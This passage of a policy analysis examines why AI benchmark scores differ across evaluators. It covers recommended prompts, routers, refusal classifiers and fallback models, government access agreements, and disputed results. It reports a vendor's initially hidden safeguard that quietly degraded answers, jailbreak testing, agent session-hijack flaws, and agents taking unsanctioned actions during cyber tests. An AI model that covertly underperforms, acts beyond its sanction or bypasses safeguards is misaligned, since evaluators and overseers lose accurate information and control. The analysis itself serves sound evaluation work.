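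Developers also publish prompts that customers can add themselves. One is Z.ai's answer-format prompt, which accounted for the 5–10% difference in CAISI's mathematics scores. GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on OTIS-AIME with that prompt. A five-point drop would more than quadruple its share of wrong answers, from 1.4% to 6.4%.

CAISI doesn't explain the effect or break it down by benchmark. The prompt contains no mathematics, so it may help by getting the model to work in a familiar format or by making the final answer easier for the grader to find. If it only helps the grader, the scores without it understate the model's ability. The Network's hacking tests showed that prompts don't always matter this much, so evaluators can't apply a standard correction when one is missing.

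The best argument for using each developer's prompt is that the evaluator wants to measure ability, not unfamiliarity with a template. OpenAI notes that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when a user's intent is unclear. Nobody confirms in an automated test, so the run could end in failure, but OpenAI's recommended prompt tells the model to carry on. OpenAI's *GPT-5 prompting guide*, written for an earlier model, reports "significant gains" from the company's prompting advice and tools. Withholding such prompts wouldn't give the models equal conditions, because a vendor can put its preferred instructions in a hidden system prompt, while a downloaded model gets only what the evaluator supplies.

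However, a recommended prompt is a form of coaching, and some developers have more resources to devote to it. A developer could try dozens of prompts on the public benchmarks that governments use and recommend the one with the best score. That score would partly reflect luck, and customers who write their own prompts might never see the same performance. When models are as closely matched as in CAISI's mathematics tests, the choice of which developers' recommendations to follow could decide the ranking.

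For comparing what models can do, developers' preferred prompts seem the better default, provided that every model gets one. Evaluators could also test every model with the same plain prompt and publish both scores, which would add little expense on short mathematics tests. A prompt that a developer recommends for all kinds of work also raises less suspicion than one written for exams.

Even a plain common prompt can lead a model to refuse. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* warns that recent Claude models may refuse requests to write out their reasoning in full, such as in a scratchpad before the answer. Test templates often include such instructions. Anthropic permits requests for a short explanation, so a small change in wording could determine whether Claude answers.

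### Routers and fallback models

In ChatGPT, the name "GPT-5" covered several models. OpenAI explains in the GPT-5 system card that a router chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools needed and any request to think hard. OpenAI kept training the router on signals such as when users switched models. Users who reached their usage limits got smaller versions. The same question could therefore go to a different model a month later, even if none of the models had changed.

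The API gave direct access to the reasoning model, so an evaluator could bypass the router. This makes a test easier to repeat, but the result applies to one component of ChatGPT and not to the mix of models that its users got.

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it said that separate AI systems called classifiers would look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival (distillation). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened. Anthropic had tuned the classifiers cautiously and expected them to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average is of little use to an evaluator, because a benchmark may consist entirely of biology or hacking questions.

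Unlike the apps, the API returns a refusal by default, and evaluators have to turn on fallback models themselves. The refusal arrives as a successful response, often with no text, so a program that checks only for errors can send a blank answer to the grader.

If the evaluator turns on Anthropic's default fallback, the company chooses the replacement model based on the type of request. It doesn't publish its choices for each model, but every response includes the name of the model that wrote it. After one fallback, the API usually sends later requests in the same conversation straight to the replacement for about an hour. An agent that trips a classifier on its third step could therefore spend the rest of the task running on a weaker model.

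Results can also depend on where the model runs. According to UK AISI's *Fallbacks*, which documents the institute's Inspect software, Inspect gives a warning and ignores the fallback setting when Claude runs on Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud. The same test could therefore produce a mixture of two models' answers on Anthropic's API and a series of refusals on those clouds.

### A safeguard that users were not supposed to notice

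Anthropic originally planned to keep one of Fable 5's safeguards invisible. *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026) quotes the system card, which describes measures against requests to help develop frontier language models. Anthropic would make Fable less effective on these requests instead of refusing them or switching models. Its methods included rewriting the prompt, adding "steering vectors" (numbers that push the model's internal calculations in a chosen direction) and lightly retraining a small part of the model.

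Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic. But a government test of whether models can speed up AI research might consist almost entirely of such requests. Without the disclosure in the system card, evaluators could easily have mistaken the weakened answers for the best the model could do.

After researchers protested, Anthropic agreed within two days of the launch to make the safeguard visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson told Fortune (2026). The API now reports refusals in this category the same way it reports other refusals. The episode shows that a vendor can selectively weaken answers and that outsiders may depend on the vendor to disclose this. It isn't evidence that vendors secretly do this in government tests.

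Visible safeguards can also change scores when a vendor adjusts them. Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 in June and later restored it with an additional cybersecurity classifier. The benchmark company Mercor then tested Fable 5 on its software engineering test, APEX-SWE. The model scored 54.8%, roughly 10 points below its June result, while Opus 4.8 scored 45.3%. If the classifier diverted tasks to Opus 4.8 and those tasks scored at that model's average, it would have had to divert about half of the test to cause the drop. Scores on Mercor's professional-services tests hardly changed, as one would expect if the classifier was responsible.

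### How refusals bias a capability score

Suppose a filter blocks a share r of a benchmark's tasks. The model succeeds on a share a of the tasks it is allowed to attempt, and it would have succeeded on a share b of the blocked ones. Its score without the filter would be

**T = (1 − r)a + rb**

An evaluator who sees only the filtered model doesn't know b. Each of the three common ways to score the blocked tasks has its own error. In the table, f is the fallback model's success rate on those tasks. The last two columns give percentages for Claude Fable 5.1.

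| Treatment of blocked tasks | Reported score | Error | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | SRE Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | (1 − r)a | −rb | 79.0 | 10.7 |
| Use the fallback's answers | (1 − r)a + rf | r(f − b) | 85.0 | 22.9 |
| Leave out | a | r(a − b) | 86.5 | 41.8 |

The first two rows of results come from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and the third is calculated from its counts. On SRE Bench, a benchmark about maintaining online services, fallback models took part in 195 of 262 tasks. The published percentages correspond to 60 successes, 32 of which involved a fallback. Fable therefore solved 28 of the 67 tasks it attempted alone, or about 42%.

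None of these figures is the score Fable would get without its filter. If it would have solved 30% of the 195 blocked tasks, its unfiltered score would be about 33%. Counting refusals as failures would then understate that score by 22 points, and using the fallback would understate it by 10. Leaving out the blocked tasks would overstate it by 9, because the remaining tasks were easier for the model.

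Counting refusals as failures can only lower a capability score, and it lowers the scores of better models more. If a filter blocks 20% of the tasks for two models, one that would have solved 90% of those tasks loses 18 points, while one that would have solved half of them loses 10, so the gap between the two models narrows by eight points.

Broad averages can hide how much refusals affect a model's scores. DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that counting Fable 5's refusals as failures lowered its Vals Index only from 75.14% to 74.92%. On GPQA-Diamond, which CAISI also uses, its score fell from 93.18% to 55.56% and its rank from second to 94th. Neither GPQA score measures Fable 5 alone, since Opus 4.8 supplied a large share of the correct answers in the higher one.

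Agent tasks need closer inspection because a refusal may come late. When the biology company LatchBio tested Fable 5.1, on all but one of its benchmarks most refusals came after the model had started its analysis. In the median such case, the model had run four commands and written about 1,900 tokens before refusing. In a table of results, such a refusal looks as if the model began the work and then failed.

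UK AISI warns that Inspect by default usually scores a refused task as zero, which is "indistinguishable from a genuine failure". The software can instead report an error, and it records both the category of a refusal and any fallback. The number of retries allowed also matters, because a model may answer on a second attempt. One of Inspect's agents retries a refusal three times by default, while the ReAct agent that CAISI uses doesn't retry. If evaluators published a refusal rate for each benchmark, readers could see how much the scoring rule could have changed the result.

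### One model under two names

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology filters and is available to everyone. Organisations working in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Fable and Mythos should score almost the same on many tasks. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, gives 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos on a test of scientific research, a gap that could easily be noise. But for hacking and protein design, the "Fable 5.2" column contains only Mythos's scores, such as 76.3% on the hacking test CyScenarioBench. Although the cells are labelled, a reader who copies the column will credit Fable with abilities that its ordinary customers can't use.

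Fable 5.2's hacking score would depend on how flagged requests are handled. In most Claude apps, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8, so the test would largely measure Opus 4.8. Through the API without a fallback, those requests are blocked, so the score could be close to zero. When Anthropic ran hacking tests on the original Fable 5 with blocking on, the filters kept it from making any progress.

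Filters can lower scores outside the areas they are meant to cover, as happened with the previous generation of models. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long tasks on a computer's command line, Vellum reports Anthropic's scores as 60.9% for Mythos 5.1, 55.8% for Fable 5.1 and 52.3% for the cheaper Opus 5. The filter on Fable 5.1 therefore removed more than half of Mythos 5.1's lead over Opus 5. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) reports that the affected tasks had no cybersecurity content. Vellum attributes the gap to an earlier, less precise version of the safeguards, so customers may have got better results than the published 55.8%.

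### Testing with the safeguards off

CAISI was right to test the American models' capabilities without filters and their safeguards with filters, because a refusal counts as a failure when the model is supposed to find a software flaw but as a success when it is supposed to turn away a criminal.

An agency that wants to know how far American AI has advanced would learn little from testing a model with its filters on. Filters don't remove the model's abilities, which remain available to the developer, approved customers and anyone who steals the weights or gets around the safeguards. But the agency needs the filters on if it wants to know how an ordinary user could misuse the model. Calling a model unsafe after testing it without filters would be unfair to a vendor that relies mainly on them for protection.

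With "safeguards off", CAISI disabled only the systems around the models, so the models could still refuse requests because of their training. These refusals could have lowered a capability score slightly, although GLM-5.2 never refused in the ten exploit-development tasks that CAISI used to test safeguards.

The public can't repeat the capability tests on the American models. ExploitBench and CTF-Archive are public, so anyone can give their tasks to GPT-5.5, but an ordinary account only gives access to the version with filters. If the score is lower than CAISI's, an outsider can count the visible refusals but can't tell what the model would have done if it hadn't refused. An organisation approved for fewer restrictions could get closer, but its configuration might still differ from the one CAISI received under its agreements with the developers.

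Outsiders can at least access the versions that CAISI used for the safeguard tests. But they don't have CAISI's 30 malicious cybersecurity requests or its biology questions, and the vendor may have adjusted the filters since then. Anthropic has already changed Fable 5's biology safeguards to block fewer harmless requests.

Readers also can't tell from CAISI's two sets of results how much the filters reduce capability. For exploit development, CAISI recorded how many messages each public version completed before blocking or refusing, up to 300, but not how good the resulting exploits were.

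CAISI compares Chinese models that anyone can download with American models in a configuration that few people can use. Its estimate that GLM-5.2 lags by four months in cybersecurity therefore describes a gap in the underlying technology. The practical gap is probably smaller for an attacker with no special access, who might even find an open model that never refuses more useful.

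## What access agreements and terms of service allow

CAISI could test the American models without their filters because the developers agreed to it. Such agreements determine which version of a model an institute receives, and they may also limit what it can publish. Neither the American nor the British government has published the detailed terms, so outsiders have to infer them from announcements and from how the institutes have used their access.

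### The American agreements

The American centre, CAISI, announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the agreements gave NIST access to each company's major new models before and after public release, but did not provide for public transparency about the tests. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. In May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

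According to the May announcement, developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, staff from other agencies can take part in evaluations, and some of the work can take place in classified environments. CAISI can also assess models after release, which is the closest the announcement comes to a right to re-test. But it doesn't specify how long a developer must keep a tested version available, or whether the developer may review or block a report before publication.

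By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. It had published only a small fraction of these evaluations, and its public assessments focus on Chinese models.

The agreements may partly explain why CAISI publishes more detail about DeepSeek's models than about American ones. CAISI can download V4 Pro and publish its findings without DeepSeek's permission, but a detailed report on an American model could reveal information that the developer shared in confidence. CAISI's mandate to assess "adversary" systems would produce the same pattern, though, and no public evidence shows which explanation matters more.

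### Britain's arrangements

UK AISI's access dates back to a testing agreement with leading companies at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations* describes the institute's aim as assessing new models "before and after they are deployed", but AISI has no legal power to require this.

The institute's first published results came from tests in April 2024 on five models, all of which it anonymised, as Longterm Wiki notes. The models were already available to the public, so the anonymity can't have been protecting an unreleased product. It may have been meant to avoid a public ranking, but it also prevented anyone from repeating the tests on the same models.

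The institute later received much more access. The law firm Burges Salmon reports that OpenAI provided "helpful-only" variants for the institute's safeguard tests of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. These variants answer requests that the public model would refuse. OpenAI also let the testers read its safety monitor's reasoning. Ordinary customers can get neither, so an outside team could not repeat this work even with the institute's prompts.

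Access can change quickly, as it did in September 2026. UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release, but about a week later Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute. This was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release testing, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*.

The White House had asked both companies to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) cites a Politico report that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. A senior official told Politico that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". That is hard to reconcile with the British test of GPT-6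 Astra, unless American officials had finished testing the model first.

The request reportedly also covered Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, all released on 22 September (Kelly, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, 2026). The administration then reversed its position, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarised in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 12 October 2026).

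The next table sets out what the public can learn about the two institutes' terms.

| Term | CAISI | UK AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the agreements | Unpublished | Detailed terms unpublished |
| Models covered | Major new models from each company, before and after release | Whatever each company chooses to provide, plus anything on public sale |
| Safeguards | Often reduced or removed | Sometimes removed |
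| Confidentiality | Terms not public | Terms not public |
| Vendor review before publication | Not public | Not public |
| Right to return to the tested version | Not public | Not public |

The last row matters most for reproducibility. UK AISI has called repeat evaluations "essential" for tracking capabilities and safeguards over time, but it depends on the vendors to make them possible.

### What an ordinary customer may do

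Anyone without an access agreement has to follow the vendor's terms of service. The large vendors' terms don't generally forbid benchmarks. Amazon and Google, which sell access to other developers' models through their cloud services, have for years expressly permitted benchmarks on two conditions. Customers who publish results must include everything needed to replicate the test, and they must let the cloud company benchmark the customers' own products.

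Taken literally, the first condition is stricter than either institute's practice. But CAISI hasn't named the cloud services it used to access the American models, and government agencies often negotiate their own contracts, so the clause may never have applied to its tests.

Other clauses restrict who can do the testing. Under the terms in force in 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all barred customers from using their services to develop competing models. This is no obstacle for a government institute or a university. The restriction is less clear for a rival developer, because running a benchmark isn't training a model, but the results could well influence what the developer trains next.

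Chinese developers face even tighter restrictions. OpenAI doesn't offer its API in mainland China, and since September 2025 Anthropic has barred majority Chinese-owned companies from its services, wherever they operate. DeepSeek and Z.ai have the strongest motive to check CAISI's figures, but they can't openly re-run the tests of American models and would have to rely on a third party.

The number of queries is rarely a problem, because vendors sell their APIs for automated use. Detecting a three-point drop in a score takes a few thousand answers, which is a small number by commercial standards, and a tester who stays within the rate limits is unlikely to stand out.

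OpenAI's terms of use from December 2024 prohibit customers from bypassing its protective measures, which an outsider would have to attempt to repeat CAISI's jailbreak tests. OpenAI could suspend the account before the tests are finished. Testers who use the most effective attacks may also be the most likely to lose access, so the tests that outsiders manage to finish could make a model look safer than it is.

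A safe harbour would reduce this problem. The vendor would promise not to sue people who test in good faith and report dangerous findings privately before publishing them. The promise would also have to cover account suspensions, because an automated system can block a tester before a lawyer reviews the case.

Vendors can reasonably object that criminals can also claim to be doing research. They could address this by registering testers in advance or offering a quick appeal after a suspension, though registration would let them identify testers' accounts and treat those accounts better. Neither measure would give outsiders the filter-free versions that CAISI used for its capability scores.

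### How the terms can bend a comparison

Suppose two models are equally good and each test has a standard error of four points. The first vendor has no say over publication. The second sees its result in advance, knows its model's true level from its own much larger tests, and allows publication only if the score is at least that high. Half of the second vendor's results would go unpublished, and the rest would average about 3.2 points above the model's true level. The second model would look better even though every published score was measured honestly.

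There is no public evidence that either institute gives vendors such a veto. A weaker right to comment on drafts could still introduce bias, because a vendor has a strong reason to report a broken task that lowered its model's score and little reason to report a lenient grader that raised it. If American developers can comment and Chinese ones can't, corrections will tend to favour American models. The institutes could avoid this by checking every model's results for any fault a vendor reports.

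Unequal access can distort estimates of how far one group of models trails another. Suppose an American model reaches some level of hacking skill in May, but its developer doesn't share it with a government institute, which first sees that skill in a rival's model in July. When an open model matches it in November, the institute will report a lag of four months, although the true lag is six. An arrangement like the one in September 2026, when Anthropic initially offered Mythos 5.1 only to a group of American organisations, could have distorted UK AISI's estimates in this way. An ordinary API account would not have given the institute access to the missing model.

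Short test windows tend to lower the scores of the newest models. Evaluators may spend months finding good prompts and tools for a released model, but only weeks on an unreleased one. If the extra work would have added five points, the newer model's score is five points too low, and progress looks slower than it is. Hosting conditions can also limit testing, as when UK AISI and CAISI based Kimi K3's cyber rating on a single benchmark.

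The tested version can also differ from the public one, sometimes because the developer has fixed flaws that the test found. According to Burges Salmon, CAISI found two vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent that could let an attacker take over a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack succeeded about half the time, and OpenAI deployed fixes within one business day. If the fixes worked, the success rate in a re-test a week later would have been near zero. Both rates would be correct, but a table that listed one without its date would mislead readers.

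UK AISI's safeguard tests found more than a dozen vulnerabilities, which led OpenAI to change its product, policy enforcement and classifier training. This is a good use of early access for safety, but it means that a developer who shares a model early may get a worse published result than one whose model is tested after its faults have been repaired.

### What vendors are protecting

Vendors have good reasons to keep some of this private, and security is probably the strongest. An unreleased model with its filters removed can be dangerous even when the tester is careful, and a developer that lends one out can't fully control what happens next. In July 2026 UK AISI ran cyber tests on agents that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and recorded 19 unsanctioned actions across 122 runs. According to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*,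 the institute found no resulting harm outside the tests, but the agents had internet access, tools and credentials as well as reduced safeguards.

The White House also said officials wanted to make sure that American systems were secure before partners received the new models. If a model can find unpatched flaws, a few weeks' delay could be worth having a less complete British trend line.

Trade secrets are a second concern. The Congressional Research Service says companies in a government testing programme may face more probing questions about their models' architecture, training data and the results of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). It also warns that storing such details in federal systems would create a target for attackers. A developer that expects its answers to leak will presumably share less.

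Some results would help criminals directly. A working jailbreak, or a list of biology questions that a model answers too well, should stay private at least until the vendor has fixed the problem. The questions may need to stay private for longer.

The institutes have good reason to keep weights, attack prompts and unreleased products secret, but only a weak case for leaving out the ordinary settings of a mathematics test. Once a model is on sale, publishing its snapshot name, the test date, the temperature and the number of attempts would reveal almost nothing to a thief or a rival, and it would let another team get much closer to the original run.

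### Powers to demand access

Article 92 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate a general-purpose model if the provider's documents don't settle whether it complies with the law, or if the Commission needs to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can demand access through an API or by other technical means, including access to source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations. The AI Office performs these tasks for the Commission.

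The European Commission's power to fine providers of these models took effect on 2 August 2026. A provider that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This addresses the main weakness of the British arrangement, which is that providers can skip a test.

The AI Office's power to request access to models under the EU AI Act solves only part of the reproducibility problem. The power exists for checking compliance and risk, so the Office couldn't use it freely to compile a ranking. The Commission must also protect trade secrets, and the Act doesn't require it to publish scores. Even if a provider gives full API access, it may have changed the model since an earlier test. The EU's Code of Practice adds some reproducibility duties for companies that sign it.

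Britain is still debating whether testing should remain voluntary. After Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK pre-release tests, the campaigner Ed Newton-Rex called for mandatory testing, arguing that an institute that depends on companies volunteering their models "has no teeth". The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* counters that withholding one model may be a single decision rather than a policy. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, has defended the voluntary system without ruling out legislation.

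But a British law might not have helped much in September. If the American government asks an American company to wait and the British government orders it to hurry, the company will probably obey the American government, which can stop its exports. A law would help more when a company is reluctant for reasons of its own.

### The American framework and its secrecy

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, created another route to early access. The director of the National Security Agency uses classified benchmarks of cyber capabilities to decide which systems count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release a covered model to other trusted partners. The order calls for confidentiality and nondisclosure terms and rules out a mandatory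 licence.

These benchmarks are a government comparison designed so that outsiders can't repeat it. An intelligence agency has good reasons not to publish the hacking tests it uses, but the results have consequences. If the threshold is 50% and the test has a standard error of four points, a model whose true success rate is 48% would cross the threshold about three times in ten. The agency can share its assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a developer may not get enough detail to dispute a close result.

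The order allows companies to decline, but export controls soon raised doubts about how freely they could do so. On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department applied the controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models until 1 July, so for 19 days nobody outside the company and the government could re-run a test on either one. Even after 1 July, ordinary customers could not repeat an earlier Fable 5 test under the same conditions, because Anthropic had added a classifier to the model.

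On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and the administration cleared it for a broad release in July. OpenAI said it did not believe this kind of process "should become the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). Before the broad release, most independent evaluators could not test the model.

Critics from different parts of the political spectrum concluded that the programme was voluntary in name only. Adam Conner argues this in the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* and treats the export controls as an implicit threat to every other developer, though he concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) had already called the result a de facto system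 of preapproval in June.

The legal position is less clear. Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have created a mandatory licence without a statute, and an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog questions whether export-control rules fit the action against Anthropic. A company could in theory have sued, but a lawsuit can take longer than a product launch, so the request may work as an order whether or not a judge would uphold it. Conner's description therefore seems broadly right about the incentives, even if no law requires a licence.

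The framework remains secret. The administration completed it around the start of August, and the nonprofit Protect Democracy requested it under the Freedom of Information Act on 7 August, then sued (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In September the government released 132 pages. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, found nearly all of the substance blacked out.

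Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the text of the framework, the identities of the "trusted partners" and the legal authority for the programme. On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which totalled 60 pages. One is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July, according to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026). The government refused despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

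Keeping the capability threshold secret is easy to defend, since an adversary could learn from it what American agencies worry about. There seems to be less reason to keep the public from knowing whether a developer can correct a score before officials act on it, or how long the government may keep access to a model.

Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, adds that outsiders don't know which models the framework covers or whether it stops developers from sharing them with foreign governments. Restrictions on sharing directly affect the British results. In September, an unpublished policy kept at least one leading model out of UK AISI's tests. In October, the administration reportedly dropped that policy without publishing a rule to replace it.

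## Cases where the same test gave different scores

When two scores for nominally the same model and benchmark are both public, readers can try to work out why they differ. About a dozen such pairs are reasonably well documented. Some involve government institutes, but the best-explained pairs come from companies that ran the same test twice.

Some results appear to conflict because they come from different tests, not because anyone failed to reproduce a score. Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, lists scores of 88.2% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 28.3% on Terminal-Bench 3.0 for that model. The newer version is presumably much harder. DeepSeek's figures put V4 Pro two months behind the frontier and CAISI's put it eight months behind, but they rely on different benchmarks.

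### GLM-5.2's two scores on ExploitBench

CAISI (2026) completed its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July and released it on 17 July. The model scored 21.4% on ExploitBench, with a standard error of 0.9 points. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI published a joint page on Kimi K3 that lists GLM-5.2 at 24% on the same benchmark.

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) gives partial credit by awarding an agent up to 16 "flags" for each of the 41 V8 bugs. The easiest flags only require the agent to run the faulty code, and the hardest requires it to take over the program and run its own code. There are 656 flags in total, so a gap of 2.6 points is about 17 flags, or less than half a flag per bug.

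In its July report, CAISI states that it rebuilt the benchmark in Inspect, allowed 300 messages per task and turned on AutoNudge, a feature that reminds a stalled model to keep working. The joint page doesn't give the budget, scaffold or number of attempts for ExploitBench. The institutes updated the page on 12 August without noting what they had changed. They have not published an explanation of why the two scores differ.

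It is hard to tell whether chance could explain the gap. CAISI's margins for all four models it tested are consistent with 1,968 independent results (656 flags times three attempts). But flags from the same attempt aren't independent, because an agent that earns a hard flag has usually already earned the easier ones. How much a re-run's score would differ depends mainly on how much a model's flag count for the same bug varies between attempts. If the standard deviation is one flag, a three-attempt average has a standard error of about 0.6 points, and a gap of 2.6 points between two such averages would be surprising. If it is two flags, the standard error is about 1.1 points, and the gap could easily be due to chance. The institutes could resolve this by publishing the flag counts.

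Z.ai's model card, published in August, gives scores of 24.4% for GLM-5.2 and 32.2% for Kimi K3, which round to the joint page's 24% and 32%. In its tests of GLM-5.3, Z.ai counted a flag as earned if any of three runs earned it, which can never give a lower score than averaging the runs. Z.ai doesn't say whether this rule applied to the older models or who tested them, so the match doesn't explain the institutes' two figures.

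Kimi K3 leads GLM-5.2 by eight points on the joint page. Comparing Kimi K3's score on that page with GLM-5.2's score in the earlier report would misleadingly widen the lead to almost 11 points.

In separate tests published in July, UK AISI used different tasks but, like CAISI, found that GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6. The two models still matched when UK AISI expanded its set of narrow cyber tasks from 70 to 96 and raised the token limit twentyfold, to 50 million per task. On long simulated network attacks, however, GLM-5.2 only reached the level of the older Opus 4.5. These results support CAISI's general conclusion, but they can't show whether 21.4% or 24% is the better figure for ExploitBench.

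### CAISI against the benchmark's creators

A larger discrepancy on ExploitBench has received less attention. The benchmark's leaderboard, which Lee and Brumley, in *Real exploitation is a ladder*, present with their own results, includes two of the models that CAISI tested. Its main metric is the average share of flags earned across attempts, as Epoch AI explains. CAISI seems to use the same metric, since counting only the best of three attempts would have left 656 results and given GLM-5.2 a margin of about 1.6 points instead of 0.9. These are the scores, in per cent:

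| Model and setup | Lee and Brumley | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 68 | – |
| Mythos Preview with AutoNudge | 69 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | – |
| GPT-5.5 with AutoNudge | 34 | 40.7 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 33 | – |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex with AutoNudge | 41 | – |

With AutoNudge on, Mythos Preview leads GPT-5.5 by 35 points in the creators' tests but by 16.5 in CAISI's. Both teams allowed 300 turns, and CAISI tuned its scaffold to match the public version closely. CAISI scored Mythos Preview lower and GPT-5.5 higher than the creators did, so a single flaw that lowered every score can't explain the difference.

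Filters might explain part of the difference in scores. CAISI tested both models with their system-level safeguards disabled, while Lee and Brumley used GPT-5.5 through its general API, where a filter could have blocked some requests. Blocked requests could account for GPT-5.5 scoring higher in CAISI's test, but not for Mythos Preview scoring lower there. Neither team has published an explanation.

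The creators' own results show how much a scaffold can affect scores. GPT-5.5's score rose from 29% to 41% when it ran in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, with AutoNudge on. Codex was also cheaper, at about $10 per attempt without AutoNudge, compared with $51 for the plain scaffold.

AutoNudge messages a model when it has gone 50 turns without submitting work, has used three-quarters of its turns, or tries to stop early. The third of the benchmark's five levels is controlling memory inside V8's security sandbox. With these messages, GPT-5.5 earned at least one flag at that level on 22 bugs, up from 13, while Gemini 3.1 Pro fell from 16 bugs to eight.

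Gemini's results fell when it was given reminders, but failed API connections probably explain much of the drop. API failures that ended attempts early became about three times as common. Gemini also reached the faulty code on fewer bugs, 29 instead of 40, although that step mostly requires reading the patch, which the agent has from the start.

Scores also depend on how attempts are combined. The leaderboard averages them, but the paper's main results count a flag if any of three attempts earned it. On the bugs where Mythos Preview ran its own code, it typically did so in two of three attempts. That earns full marks under the paper's rule and two-thirds under the leaderboard's, so two teams could report different "ExploitBench scores" from the same runs.

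Lee and Brumley limit turns instead of time because a time limit penalises models with slow hosts. On ExploitGym, a related benchmark with a two-hour limit, some models got about eight times as many turns as others. In Z.ai's tests, GLM-5.3 solved 105 of ExploitGym's 869 tasks in two hours and 130 in six. Z.ai adjusted its timing for each model's typical speed. Without that adjustment, a model could score lower just because its host was busy.

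### Why CAISI's SWE-Bench scores run low

CAISI suspects that its system prompt, scaffold and token budget lower its scores on SWE-Bench Verified, but it doesn't name the evaluators who get higher scores or report testing each factor separately.

The explanation is plausible, since Epoch AI's post on why benchmarking is hard reports that switching the scaffold changes scores on this test by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. The type of API request can also affect scores. OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-Bench Verified from using its newer API, and the Chinese developer MiniMax reports a 23-point difference between its own API and the standard one on tau-bench, a customer-service test.

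Epoch AI also finds that scaffolds matter most for weaker models. CAISI uses one plain scaffold for every model, which might therefore lower the weaker models' scores more than the leaders' and exaggerate the gap between them.

CAISI's score is sometimes the higher one. It reported 87.1% for Opus 4.8, while LayerLens' *What a benchmark score actually measures* cites 81.8%. LayerLens, which sells evaluation software, uses 81.8% as an example of a score from one run "under conditions nobody wrote down", so the figure is weak evidence against CAISI's result.

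Evaluators also use different numbers of problems from the same benchmark. The full benchmark has 500, but CAISI used 489, and OpenAI used 477 for its o3 and o4-mini models because of infrastructure issues. A model that solved 70% of OpenAI's 477 would score between 66.8% and 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it did on the missing 23. That difference could change the order of two closely matched models.

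CAISI also describes its scoring in two ways. In May, it defined its scores as the percentage of tasks solved, but its July report describes the SWE-Bench score as the percentage of relevant test cases that the model's code passed. A bug fix that passes nine of ten test cases scores 0% under the first definition and 90% under the second. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro have the same rounded scores in both reports, so the difference is probably just loose wording, but an outsider repeating the test would have to guess which definition to use.

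### OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini

The best-known disputes between a developer and an independent tester date from 2025 and concern models that are now old. When OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024, it said the model could answer 25% of the questions on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Epoch AI, which created FrontierMath, tested the released model in April 2025 and got about 10% (Gülen, 2025).

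Chance can't explain the 15-point gap, which would be about three and a half times its standard error even if each side had used only 150 problems.

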